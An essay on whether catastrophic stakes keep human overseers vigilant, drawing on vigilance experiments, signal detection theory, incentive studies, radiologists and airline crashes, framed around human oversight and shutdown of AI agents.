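# Whether catastrophic stakes keep people vigilant over automated systems

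## Three ways oversight can fail: missing a warning, misjudging it and not acting

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots oversee autopilots, military officers oversee missile-warning computers, and radiologists oversee software that searches head scans for bleeding. Programmers now oversee AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in software with little or no step-by-step human direction. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the dangers that remain after technical safeguards are in place.

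Overseers often do the job badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who repeatedly grant an AI agent's requests for permission stop looking closely at them, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

One reply is that these people had little reason to care. A programmer who waves through a bad edit might lose an afternoon. Someone watching a system that could kill thousands of people would surely behave differently. As an argument, the reply has three steps:

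1. Overseers of ordinary algorithms fail because little is at stake for them.
2. Catastrophic stakes would make them attentive.
3. Attentive overseers would use their stopping power, meaning their ability and authority to halt, withdraw, shut down or retrain the system.

If all of this holds, an AI developer whose model showed signs of danger would notice the signs, recognize the threat and stop the model. But each of these steps can fail on its own. People may fail to keep watch even when a great deal depends on it. They may watch closely but be unable to tell a real threat from a false alarm. Or they may recognize the threat and still leave the system running.

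In any case of oversight, the overseer must notice the warning, judge it correctly and act on it. Gaube and colleagues divide these steps further. The overseer needs access to the relevant information and must detect and interpret it. The overseer must then be able to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist. In their hospital example, a radiologist sees that the software has misread a scan, decides that the error endangers the patient, and overrides its reading. If the errors form a pattern, a clinical lead has to suspend the software.

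People can receive a warning and still misjudge it. On the morning of 7 December 1941, a radar station on northern Oahu detected the first wave of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the crew reported a large number of aircraft approaching from the north. The lieutenant who took the report assumed that they were a scheduled flight from the mainland and dismissed it, even though the staff of his center had been on high alert for weeks.

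### Noticing: Mackworth's clock

Research on vigilance began with British airborne radar observers in the Second World War, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for the blips that marked German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, these observers were extensively trained and obviously motivated, but they missed more and more submarines as the watch went on. The submarines they missed were free to attack Allied shipping. This is some evidence against the first step of the argument, though wartime patrols are not controlled experiments, and the observers were also dealing with long flights and crude equipment.

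In 1943 the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out what was going wrong. His clock test, published in 1948, reduced the job to watching a pointer and reporting when it skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second, and skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes. Observers' accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and kept falling gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Those who took a half-hour break after the first thirty minutes recovered fully.

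"Vigilance decrement" is psychologists' term for the decline in a watcher's performance as time on a task increases. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of a driver who misses an exit on the way home.

Two of Mackworth's variations bear on stakes. In one, observers also watched a board showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth warned them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals. This made no difference to their performance. In the other, observers waited for instructions by telephone, which hurt their performance overall, but they improved sharply when a single call after an hour encouraged them to try harder. Shalev treats the call as a motivating message. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, groups it with rest breaks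 as an interruption and reports that merely urging people to be attentive had no effect. The call both encouraged the observers and interrupted them, so its effect is consistent with either explanation.

People can also miss a warning through automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. A driver who trusts the blind-spot light and no longer turns to look is complacent in this sense, even if wide awake. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency appears when other work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation, since a busy operator may care very much about the outcome and still neglect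 the automated system to watch the instrument that gave trouble last time.

### Judging: sensitivity and the response threshold

A person who misses a signal may have failed to tell it from the background, or may have suspected something and kept quiet. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) set out the basic scheme in *Beyond detection rate*. Each event is either a signal or noise, and the observer either responds or does not, so there are four outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm (a warning of a threat that does not exist) and a correct rejection.

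Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a watcher tells real signals from harmless ones, apart from any general readiness to raise the alarm. A cook who can tell by smell whether it is the toast or the wiring that is burning has high sensitivity. In the standard version of the theory,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The response threshold is how probable a threat must seem before the watcher acts. One parent telephones the doctor at the first sign of a fever and another waits two days. They may be equally good at recognizing a serious illness, but the first has the lower threshold, and so will have fewer misses and more false alarms.

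This distinction affects how to interpret the vigilance decrement. In many experiments, false alarms fall along with hits, which suggests that observers have become more reluctant to report. *The vigilance decrement* describes the psychologist A. Craig's analysis of 30 published experiments, which found strong support for the explanation that people expect too many signals at first, then learn how rare they are and reduce their responses to match. Other experiments found a loss of sensitivity, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. When observers make almost no false alarms from the start, reluctance to report can appear in the measurements as lost sensitivity. So can lapses, when the observer is not paying attention at all. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation covers every task.

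The second step of the argument depends on which explanation is right. Higher stakes could plausibly overcome an observer's reluctance. But an observer whose mind has wandered is not weighing anything when the blip appears, so higher stakes can help only if they stop the mind from wandering. Experiments with rewards and losses can test whether they do.

### One real alarm in a thousand

Rare threats make judgment difficult even with an excellent alarm. Suppose that an alarm catches 99% of threats, sounds in 1% of harmless checks, and that one check in 100,000 is a threat. Its d′ is about 4.65. Ten million checks would then turn out like this:

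| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (100 checks) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless (9,999,900 checks) | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Of the 100,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about one in 1,000. An overseer who has answered 500 alarms has roughly a 61% chance of never having seen a real one.

Should the overseer act on such an alarm? Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the intervention is a waste if there is no threat. Standing by has an expected cost of pM. Intervening is therefore the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

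p > F / (F + M).

(This assumes that a justified intervention prevents the whole loss and costs nothing in itself. A shutdown that only sometimes works would need a higher p.)

If a miss causes 10,000 times as much loss as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1 in 10,001 chance that the alarm is real, or about 0.01%. An alarm that is real one time in 1,000 is well over that threshold, so acting on every alarm is right even though nearly all are false. Over ten million checks, the overseer loses about 100,000F to false alarms, where F is the loss from one false alarm, and prevents losses of 990,000F. The observers in Craig's analysis drifted toward responding about as often as signals occurred, which takes account of how rare threats are but not how much harm they do. Someone who did that here would ignore nearly every alarm.

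The argument is right that stakes matter. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to people checking AI work, defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues more generally that the same detector should raise alarms more readily as the possible loss grows.

But moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms and leaves d′ unchanged. To catch 99.9% of threats instead of 99%, the alarm in the example would have to sound in about 6% of harmless checks instead of 1%. Over ten million checks, that would add about 490,000 false alarms and catch, on average, about one more threat. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than half a million times as bad as a false alarm. If it is more than about 10 million times as bad, the rule is to intervene even when the alarm is silent. Nobody is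 then judging anything, and the system might as well be off. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that in the limiting case, where false alarms do no harm, rejecting everything would catch every error.

Sensitivity can improve only through better evidence. In that paper's model, the chance of a miss at a fixed false-alarm rate depends on the size of the error and the precision of the check. Precision comes from baseline evidence, human skill applied over a number of inspection steps, and automated tools. The harm a miss would cause is not in the formula, but it can still matter indirectly, since people who fear a disaster may pay for more inspections, better tools or a second opinion.

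*Removable Defects* suggests that this route is practical. In its model, the amount of checking needed grows only with the logarithm of the severity of the loss, so a thousandfold rise in severity calls for a modest increase in checking. But a detector that must learn from data what a fatal event looks like needs labeled fatal examples in direct proportion to the severity, and no large collection of catastrophes exists. Repeated checks by people also help less if the checkers are all tired in the same way or trust the same dashboard.

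### Acting: authority, cost and drift

An overseer who has judged a warning correctly still needs permission, skill and some willingness to be blamed before intervening. Gaube and colleagues say that intervention depends on all of these, and on the effort, economic cost and damage to reputation it brings. They warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it creates an illusion of control. Productivity targets can also undermine oversight by rewarding people who accept the system's outputs quickly. Greater vigilance does not remove these obstacles, because inattention does not cause them.

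Organizations can also talk themselves out of acting. In her study of NASA, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards. For example, a restaurant's rules might say that the fire door stays shut. One hot evening the staff prop it open and nothing happens. By August they open it every night, and they tell a new cook who asks that this is how the kitchen works. This happens even though everyone can see the open door and no one would say that fires are unimportant.

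### Large stakes and felt stakes

The argument's threshold rule uses only the size of the catastrophic stakes. People's vigilance may depend instead on whether the loss feels real, whether it would come soon, and whether it would fall on the person watching. A pilot who misses a warning may die within minutes, while an inspector who passes a cracked dam may have retired and moved away by the time it fails. The radar observers over the Bay of Biscay were somewhere in between, since the ships that a missed submarine might sink were not their own. Mackworth's danger zone existed only in a briefing, so its failure to help is evidence about stakes that people hear described, but it doesn't settle how fear affects vigilance.

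The rule can also account for who bears the loss. In the earlier example, a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the overseer personally bears the whole loss from a false alarm (the lost day, the angry manager) and only a hundredth of the loss from a miss, a miss is only 100 times as bad for the overseer. The threshold for acting then rises from about 0.01% to about 1%, well above the one-in-1,000 chance that the alarm is real. A self-interested overseer who noticed every alarm and judged the odds perfectly would still ignore them all. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the threshold would fall only to about 0.1%, where acting and ignoring the alarm are about equally good for the overseer. If the employer instead absorbed 99% of the loss from each false alarm, the threshold would return to about 0.01%, and acting on the alarms would again be in the overseer's interest.

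## Laboratory experiments that raise the price of inattention

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people's vigilance declines over time, and these lead to different predictions about the effect of higher stakes.

According to resource theories, watching draws on a limited supply of attention that only rest can replenish. Tired watchers may therefore perform worse even if they are as motivated as ever. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) point out in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* that, on this view, higher stakes might even make the decline steeper, because people who try harder would use up the supply sooner.

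According to mindlessness theory, vigilance lapses because a monotonous task bores the watcher, who stops directing attention to it and carries on out of habit, as a driver does on an empty motorway. If so, money or danger should help, because either gives the watcher a reason to stay engaged.

According to the opportunity-cost theory, which Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013, people stop paying attention because they have other uses for it, not because a mental resource runs out. Attention can serve only a few tasks at once, so watching a screen means giving up something else, such as planning the weekend. When the alternative seems worth more, watching starts to feel like an effort and attention shifts to the alternative. Higher stakes should prevent this, as long as they stay high for the whole watch.

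The dispute is still open, though Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. If resource theories are right, catastrophic stakes can't keep anyone fully attentive through a long watch, whereas the opportunity-cost theory implies that they might, but only if the watcher feels those stakes from one minute to the next.

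### One large loss against many small ones

Esterman's group uses a task in which black-and-white photographs fade into one another, about one every 0.8 seconds. Nine in ten show cities and the rest show mountains. Participants press a key for every city but not for mountains. Holding back is difficult because pressing soon becomes a habit.

In 2014 the group compared people who got no reward with people who could earn money or an earlier finish by doing well. All the rewarded groups had a higher d′ (they told mountains from cities more reliably) and steadier reaction times. But their performance declined over the session about as fast as the unrewarded group's.

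This looks like good evidence for resource theories, but participants may instead have had less and less reason to try. When each error costs a little money, the amount left to lose shrinks as the task proceeds. If $18 is spread over 72 mountains at 25 cents each, only $9 is still at risk halfway through, and $3.60 after eight minutes.

The 2016 study was designed to tell these explanations apart. Everyone began with $18. In the ten-minute small-loss version, each mistaken press on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the large-loss version, a mistaken press on one particular mountain, marked with a green outline, cost the whole $18. The researchers told participants that this mountain would appear at a random time, but it always appeared after ten minutes of a twelve-minute task. The analysis covered only the first ten minutes. In both versions, holding back for a mountain counted only if the participant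 had pressed for the city just before it, so nobody could protect the money by never pressing.

Four groups each did the task twice. The table gives the average change in d′ per minute:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | Small losses: −0.08 | One large loss: −0.01 |
| Experiment 1b | One large loss: −0.105 | Small losses: −0.07 |
| Experiment 2 | No money: −0.105 | One large loss: −0.003 |
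| Experiment 3 | One large loss: −0.03 | One large loss: +0.02 |

Only the four declines of 0.07 or more were statistically distinguishable from zero. A slope of −0.08 per minute adds up to a large fall of 0.8 over ten minutes. For example, if someone started with a d′ of 3.4 and wrongly held back on 2% of cities throughout, that fall would cut their success rate on mountains from about 91% to about 71%.

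In Experiment 1a, the prospect of one large loss apparently eliminated the decline. In Experiment 1b, where the large-loss version came first, the decline was as steep as in the group that had no money at stake. Practice is one possible reason for the difference. A new task demands more of working memory, which might exhaust people whatever the reward. People who have already done the task once know how long and hard it is and can decide how much effort to make. The other possible reason is that an $18 loss may seem more exciting after ten minutes of playing for quarters.

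Experiment 3 removed the contrast by giving people the large-loss version twice. Their performance held steady the second time, which favors practice as the explanation. But it also did not decline significantly the first time, even though the Experiment 1b group had declined on the same task. Esterman and colleagues suggest that the 1b group may have declined because it started unusually well and had more room to get worse, and they concede that the first-session results are mixed.

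Each group had only 18 people (17 in Experiment 1b, after the researchers excluded an outlier). The researchers had calculated that 17 would be enough to detect an effect of 1.18 standard deviations, the average in five earlier experiments. That is a very large effect, and groups this small could easily miss a more modest one. In the first session of Experiment 3, for example, the reported average and spread give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.075 to +0.01, so the true decline could have been nearly as steep as with small losses.

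The second-session result is firmer. Performance stayed level in all three groups, 54 people in total, that faced one large loss after some practice. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, because people in Experiment 1b who did the small-loss version second still declined. So the prospect of a large loss can keep people attentive for ten minutes, at least in a task they already know, which is hard to explain with a pure resource theory.

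### Paying people who are already tired

Other incentive experiments have had less success. In *Dissociating Sources of Sustained Attention Failures via Reward*, a conference poster from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Skinner, Chandra and Giesbrecht had people watch a stream of faces and cars for about 50 minutes and respond when an image stayed on the screen longer than usual. Participants in the reward group gained ten points for a hit and lost ten for a miss. Performance declined with and without rewards. The groups had only eight and nine people, however, and according to the poster, some may have been performing too well for a reward to show any benefit. Participants also gained and lost points throughout the task, as with the quarters in Esterman's small-loss version, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a single large loss.

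Robison (2018) offered money and early release from the experiment as incentives, and neither affected performance. The people who could leave early still reported being more motivated, more alert and less prone to mind wandering, so how alert people feel may be a poor guide to how well they perform. However, in *Performance In Vigilance Tasks Is Related To Both State And Contextual Motivation*, Dewar, Fraulini and colleagues (2016) found that people who received motivating instructions had more hits and fewer false alarms in a 24-minute task with 43 participants.

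Several researchers have offered incentives only after participants were tired. This is a good test of resource theories, since an incentive can't restore depleted mental resources. Esterman and colleagues describe an experiment by Hopstaken's group in which performance declined over two hours, then recovered when the researchers introduced an incentive. Participants' pupil dilation in response to each image, a measure of arousal, also recovered.

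A study with a longer follow-up was less encouraging. In *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability*, Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues (2019) had people do a task for 80 minutes without a break and unexpectedly offered them money after 60. Motivation returned to its starting level and stayed there. Performance also improved but never recovered fully, and in the last ten minutes it fell to its lowest point of the session, even though people still wanted to do well.

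Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, offered people money both early and late in a task lasting two hours and twenty minutes. The money made them faster and more accurate only in the late period, perhaps because they were already doing about as well as they could while fresh. Even then, their performance only partly recovered. Together, the late-incentive studies suggest that the decline is partly unwillingness and partly a real limit on what tired people can do. A sudden emergency would probably improve a tired crew's performance, though not to the level of a rested crew's, and perhaps not for long.

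In *Rewards Transiently and Automatically Enhance Sustained Attention*, Trach, deBettencourt and colleagues mixed an attention task with a guessing game and found that winning a round improved attention for only seconds, even though the prize did not depend on paying attention. Someone watching a reliable system gets few such moments, because there is little to respond to while the system works well.

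### Payoffs for finding rare targets

A watcher can miss a skip of Mackworth's pointer by looking away at the wrong moment. Baggage screeners and radiologists still miss rare targets even though, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, the image stays in front of them until they choose to move on.

In the standard demonstration, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) gives the usual explanation that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changes. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including making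 people respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

Paying people more for finding rare targets improves detection, as expected if the trouble is mostly a matter of threshold. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) varied how often a target appeared in a cluttered scene and how much people gained or lost by detecting or missing it. Large enough rewards brought detection of rare targets back to its earlier level. A model in which people maximize their expected reward predicted participants' behavior accurately, so they were following something close to the threshold rule for costly misses.

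Later results are more mixed. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) asked people to look for any of three targets and gave more points for the rarer ones. This reduced misses, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. The points only earned entries in a £25 lottery, so a bigger prize might have had more effect. The paper also cites two earlier studies whose findings conflict with those of Navalpakkam and colleagues.

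Money is an imperfect stand-in for a catastrophe, which people mostly know about from being told. Kunar and colleagues tested the effect of telling people about the stakes. People with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. Before starting, half read a neutral account of breast screening. The other half read a more emotional one, which stressed the harm a wrong diagnosis can do and said the research might help to save lives. The second group missed fewer cancers. They took longer to declare an image clear and had a lower threshold for reporting a cancer. Kunar and colleagues detected no gain in sensitivity, the ability to tell images with a cancer from those without, but with 20 people in each group they could have missed a small one.

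So stakes that people only read about can change what they do, although the danger zone in Mackworth's briefing did not. Such stakes seem to work mainly by making people more willing to report a target. In one exception from the same paper, signing a pledge to search carefully, after reading about the importance of finding cancers and weapons, raised people's sensitivity when they looked for a letter T among Ls. The pledge made no difference with mammograms, possibly because people already took those seriously.

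Another experiment in the paper gave participants false feedback. Those who were told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, and that most people missed 20%, then missed fewer than a control group but raised more false alarms. Those who were told that they were doing better than average rated their own effort and motivation highest, but missed as many cancers as the control group.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, examined whether very dangerous targets grab attention however rare they are, using data from drivers who had watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. The drivers missed dangerous hazards less often than mild ones. But with feedback after every clip, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. Nobody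 was in a moving car, and fear of a real collision might have changed the result.

### Radiologists reading real mammograms

The best evidence that real stakes matter comes from outside the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, argue that experiments may exaggerate how much vigilance declines over time, because volunteers know that nobody will die if they miss something. They studied 360 experts in the English breast-screening program who had read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts detected cancers at a steady rate over as many as 200 cases without a substantial break. As a session went on, they sent fewer women for further tests (4.66% at the start and 3.24% by the 200th case), mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

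This is a serious problem for applying Mackworth's results directly to important work. It is harder to say whether the stakes explain the result. The experts decided how long to spend on each case and when to take a break, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this freedom may explain it, as may the experts' motivation. A Norwegian study of the same kind of work found a small decline, with detections falling by about 5% over the first 100 cases, although Norwegian radiologists presumably care about cancer as much as English ones do. That study could not rule out other causes of the decline, such as readers putting difficult cases aside for later.

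The experts also found cancer fairly often. Screening detected it in 0.82% of the women, and each expert had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. That comes to about 40 detected cancers a year, enough to remind a reader what cancer looks like and to expect more cases.

### From an $18 loss to a catastrophe

Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable large reward might help in short, well-practiced jobs such as baggage screening. Their result is much harder to extend to catastrophes, because their participants knew that the costly mountain would appear, knew that they would lose the money themselves, and had to stay attentive for only a few minutes.

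The certainty that the marked mountain would appear may matter most. Esterman and colleagues describe the stakes in the large-loss version as constant, because the full $18 stayed at risk until the mountain appeared. But if participants thought the mountain equally likely to appear in any of the twelve minutes, the amount at stake in the next minute rose as they waited. At the start, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would appear in the next minute, which put $1.50 at stake. After ten minutes without it, the chance was 1 in 2, which put $9 at stake. In the small-loss version, about $1.80 was at stake in every minute. If participants judged the stakes one minute at a time, their performance held up when the stakes were rising and declined when they were constant. This might help to explain the order effect, because people who had done the task before had a better idea of when it would end.

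Someone guarding against a catastrophe has no such countdown. An uneventful hour doesn't make a disaster more likely in the next one, and usually makes it seem less likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster during a 30-year career with 1,800 hours on watch each year, or 3.24 million minutes in total. If the disaster would cost the watcher personally the equivalent of $10 million, about three cents is at stake each minute, which is less than the value of spending that minute planning the weekend. If the watcher somehow felt the whole of a $100 billion loss to society, the figure would be about $300 a minute. The opportunity-cost theory therefore supports the idea that catastrophic stakes keep people vigilant, but only for people who take the public's loss almost as seriously as their own and keep it in mind on uneventful days.

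Even those people would face the limits that appeared in the 80-minute experiment, where performance declined even though motivation held up. They would also be looking for something far rarer than a tumor. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which draws on millions of searches in a smartphone game called Airport Scanner, found that players were very bad at detecting extremely rare items. People adjusted well to payoffs in the experiment by Navalpakkam and colleagues, but they did so by playing many rounds and seeing what they won and lost, and nobody can learn about catastrophes that way.

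Drills are the obvious substitute. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) planted known targets among ordinary images and told people afterwards whether they had found them. This reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were the same kind as the real one. An airport can add pictures of guns to its luggage scans because everyone knows what a gun looks like, but it is much harder to plant examples of a failure that nobody has seen yet.

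## Airline pilots who monitor the autopilot

Airline cockpits are a strong test of whether high stakes keep people vigilant. Airlines select their pilots, train them for years and keep checking their skills. A pilot who misses a serious warning may kill several hundred people and will probably die with them.

Much of an airline pilot's work is monitoring. On each flight the "pilot flying" operates the controls or sets the autopilot, while the "pilot monitoring" handles the radio, reads checklists and watches for anything wrong. The pilot monitoring must also call out certain altitudes as the airplane approaches them, so that both pilots know what it is doing. Airline training departments treat these callouts as a good indicator of how well a pilot monitors in general.

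### One callout in four

In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) asked 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flight hours, to monitor flights in a full-motion simulator at a NASA research center. Each pilot monitored two arrivals, in which the airplane descends through a published series of altitudes, and one approach, in which controllers near the airport assign altitudes during the descent. Each arrival and approach required three callouts. About every two minutes, an experimenter seated behind the pilots asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

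The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one of the 16 made all nine. Long watches were not the reason, since the flights lasted 16.5 minutes on average and the pilots did about as well on the last callout as on the first. In laboratory tasks, much of the vigilance decrement appears within 15 minutes, but these pilots rarely watched for more than a few minutes without interruption.

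Interruptions also led pilots to miss callouts. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were free, but only 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. They showed no sign of arranging their other work around the callouts, perhaps because a controller on the radio expects an immediate answer.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had found a similar effect of competing work in a 1993 experiment on automation complacency. Participants had to catch an automated system's failures while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had been consistently reliable caught far fewer failures than those whose system had varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. Molloy and Parasuraman later made the automation fail only once per session, which is closer to cockpit conditions, and people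 with other tasks were again poor at catching the failure.

A missed callout is far less serious than a crash, since the airplane usually levels off anyway. Still, these were experienced professionals doing a routine part of their job, and they had good reason to look competent because someone sat behind them taking notes.

### Where the pilots' minds went

The pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight in 36% of the checks. Their minds wandered in about 10% of the checks made while they were busy with another task and 43% of those made while they were not. Interruptions also made them miss callouts, so their monitoring suffered whether or not they were interrupted.

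The pilots' minds wandered at least as often at the start of a flight as later on. If boredom had slowly worn them down, mind wandering would have increased during the flight. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how seldom the task requires their attention and can start daydreaming at once, whereas laboratory volunteers need time to learn this about their task.

Pilots had some control over when they daydreamed. During the approaches, 32 of 38 reports of off-task thoughts (84%) came in gaps when no callout was pending, though 74% of all checks during approaches fell in such gaps anyway. The arrivals had fewer gaps, and pilots' minds often wandered then while a callout was pending. When checked just after a callout was due, pilots who reported off-task thoughts had made the callout 68% of the time, compared with 91% for those who were thinking about the flight.

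Casner and Schooler link 23 of the 35 missed callouts (about 66%) to interruptions, mind wandering or both. But about 56% of all the checks found a pilot busy with something else or daydreaming, so the link explains less than it seems to. The evidence that interruptions hurt monitoring is much stronger than the evidence about mind wandering, which depends on what pilots were thinking up to two minutes after the callout.

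The two cockpit roles offer the most useful comparison for the question of stakes. At the highest level of automation, both pilots were mostly watching the same instruments. The same people reported off-task thoughts in 21% of checks as pilot flying and 41% as pilot monitoring. (The paper's counts for the monitoring role are inconsistent, and another passage implies 33%.) In a real airplane both pilots would die in the same crash, so the difference can't come from how much each has to lose. It may come from a sense of responsibility, since the pilot flying has to act on the next altitude and the pilot monitoring is there in case the other forgets.

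In an earlier simulator experiment, the same two researchers asked 18 pilots to fly an arrival into New York. The pilots reported off-task thoughts in 21% of checks when they were on course to meet the required altitudes and speeds, but in only 7% when they weren't. With more automation, they spent less time thinking about the immediate task and more time planning ahead, as designers of automation hope, and their minds wandered about as often. So pilots seem to pay attention when they can see that something is going wrong, which is no reassurance about problems they can't yet see.

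According to the opportunity-cost theory, even a pilot who fears death might daydream. Suppose that one flight in five million ends in a fatal crash, that pilots daydream for ten minutes of each flight, and that daydreaming causes all of these crashes. For a pilot who values survival at $10 million, each minute of daydreaming would then carry an expected loss of about 20 cents, and thinking about a sick child or next month's rent could easily seem worth more. Each minute of watching becomes worth less to the pilot as flying becomes safer.

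### Two crashes in which nobody was watching

Pilots might be more careful in a real airplane than in a simulator, where their lives aren't at risk. Accident reports cover flights on which something went wrong, so they can't show how often pilots are careful, but they can show whether mortal danger is enough to keep a crew watching the autopilot.

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was about to land at Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked in place failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and turned on the autopilot while they looked into the problem. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), four people were in the cockpit: a captain with 29,700 flight hours, a first officer, a flight engineer and an airline maintenance specialist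 who was riding along. The first officer removed the light's cover and jammed it while putting it back. The captain helped him and sent the flight engineer below to look for the wheel, and the specialist later went down too.

Nearly five minutes before the crash, one of the pilots probably leaned on the control wheel hard enough to switch off the part of the autopilot that held the altitude. The captain may have done it as he turned to speak to the engineer. The autopilot kept steering, but the airplane began to sink after some small reductions in engine power. A half-second chime sounded when it had lost 250 feet, but nobody remarked on it. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked the crew how things were coming along. He didn't mention the altitude, because his display sometimes gave false readings and the crew's answer sounded normal. The first officer noticed the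 altitude only seconds before the airplane hit the Everglades. Both bulbs in the light had burned out, but nothing else was wrong with the airplane. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later.

This crew took danger seriously. They were working hard on a real hazard, since the nose wheel might have collapsed on landing, but the stakes drew everyone's attention to the problem they knew about. The NTSB faulted the captain for not making sure that one pilot was watching the flight instruments.

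Asiana Airlines Flight 214 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, in clear daylight. The three pilots in the cockpit had failed to notice its falling airspeed. Casner and Schooler write that there were four, but the NTSB's report, which Albright quotes at length, places the relief captain in the cabin, and Gregor (2013) identifies only three voices in his transcript of the cockpit recording, in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation*. A trainee captain was flying. He had 9,684 flight hours but only about 33 in training flights on the Boeing 777, according to Lacagnina (2014) in *Mismanaged Descent*. The pilot monitoring had 12,307 hours and was working as an instructor for the first time. A relief first officer watched from a seat behind them.

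Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was too high, and the trainee chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster, but the autopilot started a climb. He disconnected it and pulled the engines back to idle. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains that this put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer adjusted engine power to hold the chosen speed, as it normally does. The instruments displayed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed. The trainee believed that the autothrottle was always working. Interviews with other Asiana pilots and instructors turned up similar misunderstandings, and a third pilot adds little protection against a mistake that all three might make.

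At 500 feet the airplane was descending too fast with its engines still at idle, and the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. They continued, as crews do on about 97% of such unstable approaches, according to Lacagnina. Since almost all of those flights land safely, pilots seldom learn from experience that continuing is dangerous.

The instructor noticed the low speed at about 200 feet, some 18 seconds before impact, but didn't push the engine levers forward until about seven seconds before impact. Later tests suggested that the crew could probably still have climbed away 11 seconds before impact, so he had roughly seven seconds to act and took about eleven. The crew was slow to notice the problem and then failed to act on it in time, and three passengers died.

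The trainee told investigators that during the last 500 feet he was worried about a row of lights beside the runway, which turn from white to red as an airplane gets too low. He remembered thinking that if all four turned red, he would fail the flight and be embarrassed. He raised the nose to avoid getting lower, which slowed the airplane further because the engines were idling. He plainly felt that something was at stake, but he described a fear of failing, and that fear led him to watch the lights instead of his speed.

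The NTSB blamed the poor monitoring on the crew's expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The pilots in both accidents did not know they were in mortal danger until the last few seconds. This is a general problem for the idea that danger makes people watch carefully, because pilots often have to watch carefully to discover the danger.

In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The driver was in much less danger than an airline pilot, and she was alone, because Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car. Her lapse is therefore weaker evidence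 about people whose own lives are at risk than about people overseeing systems that mainly endanger strangers.

### Why airliners so rarely crash
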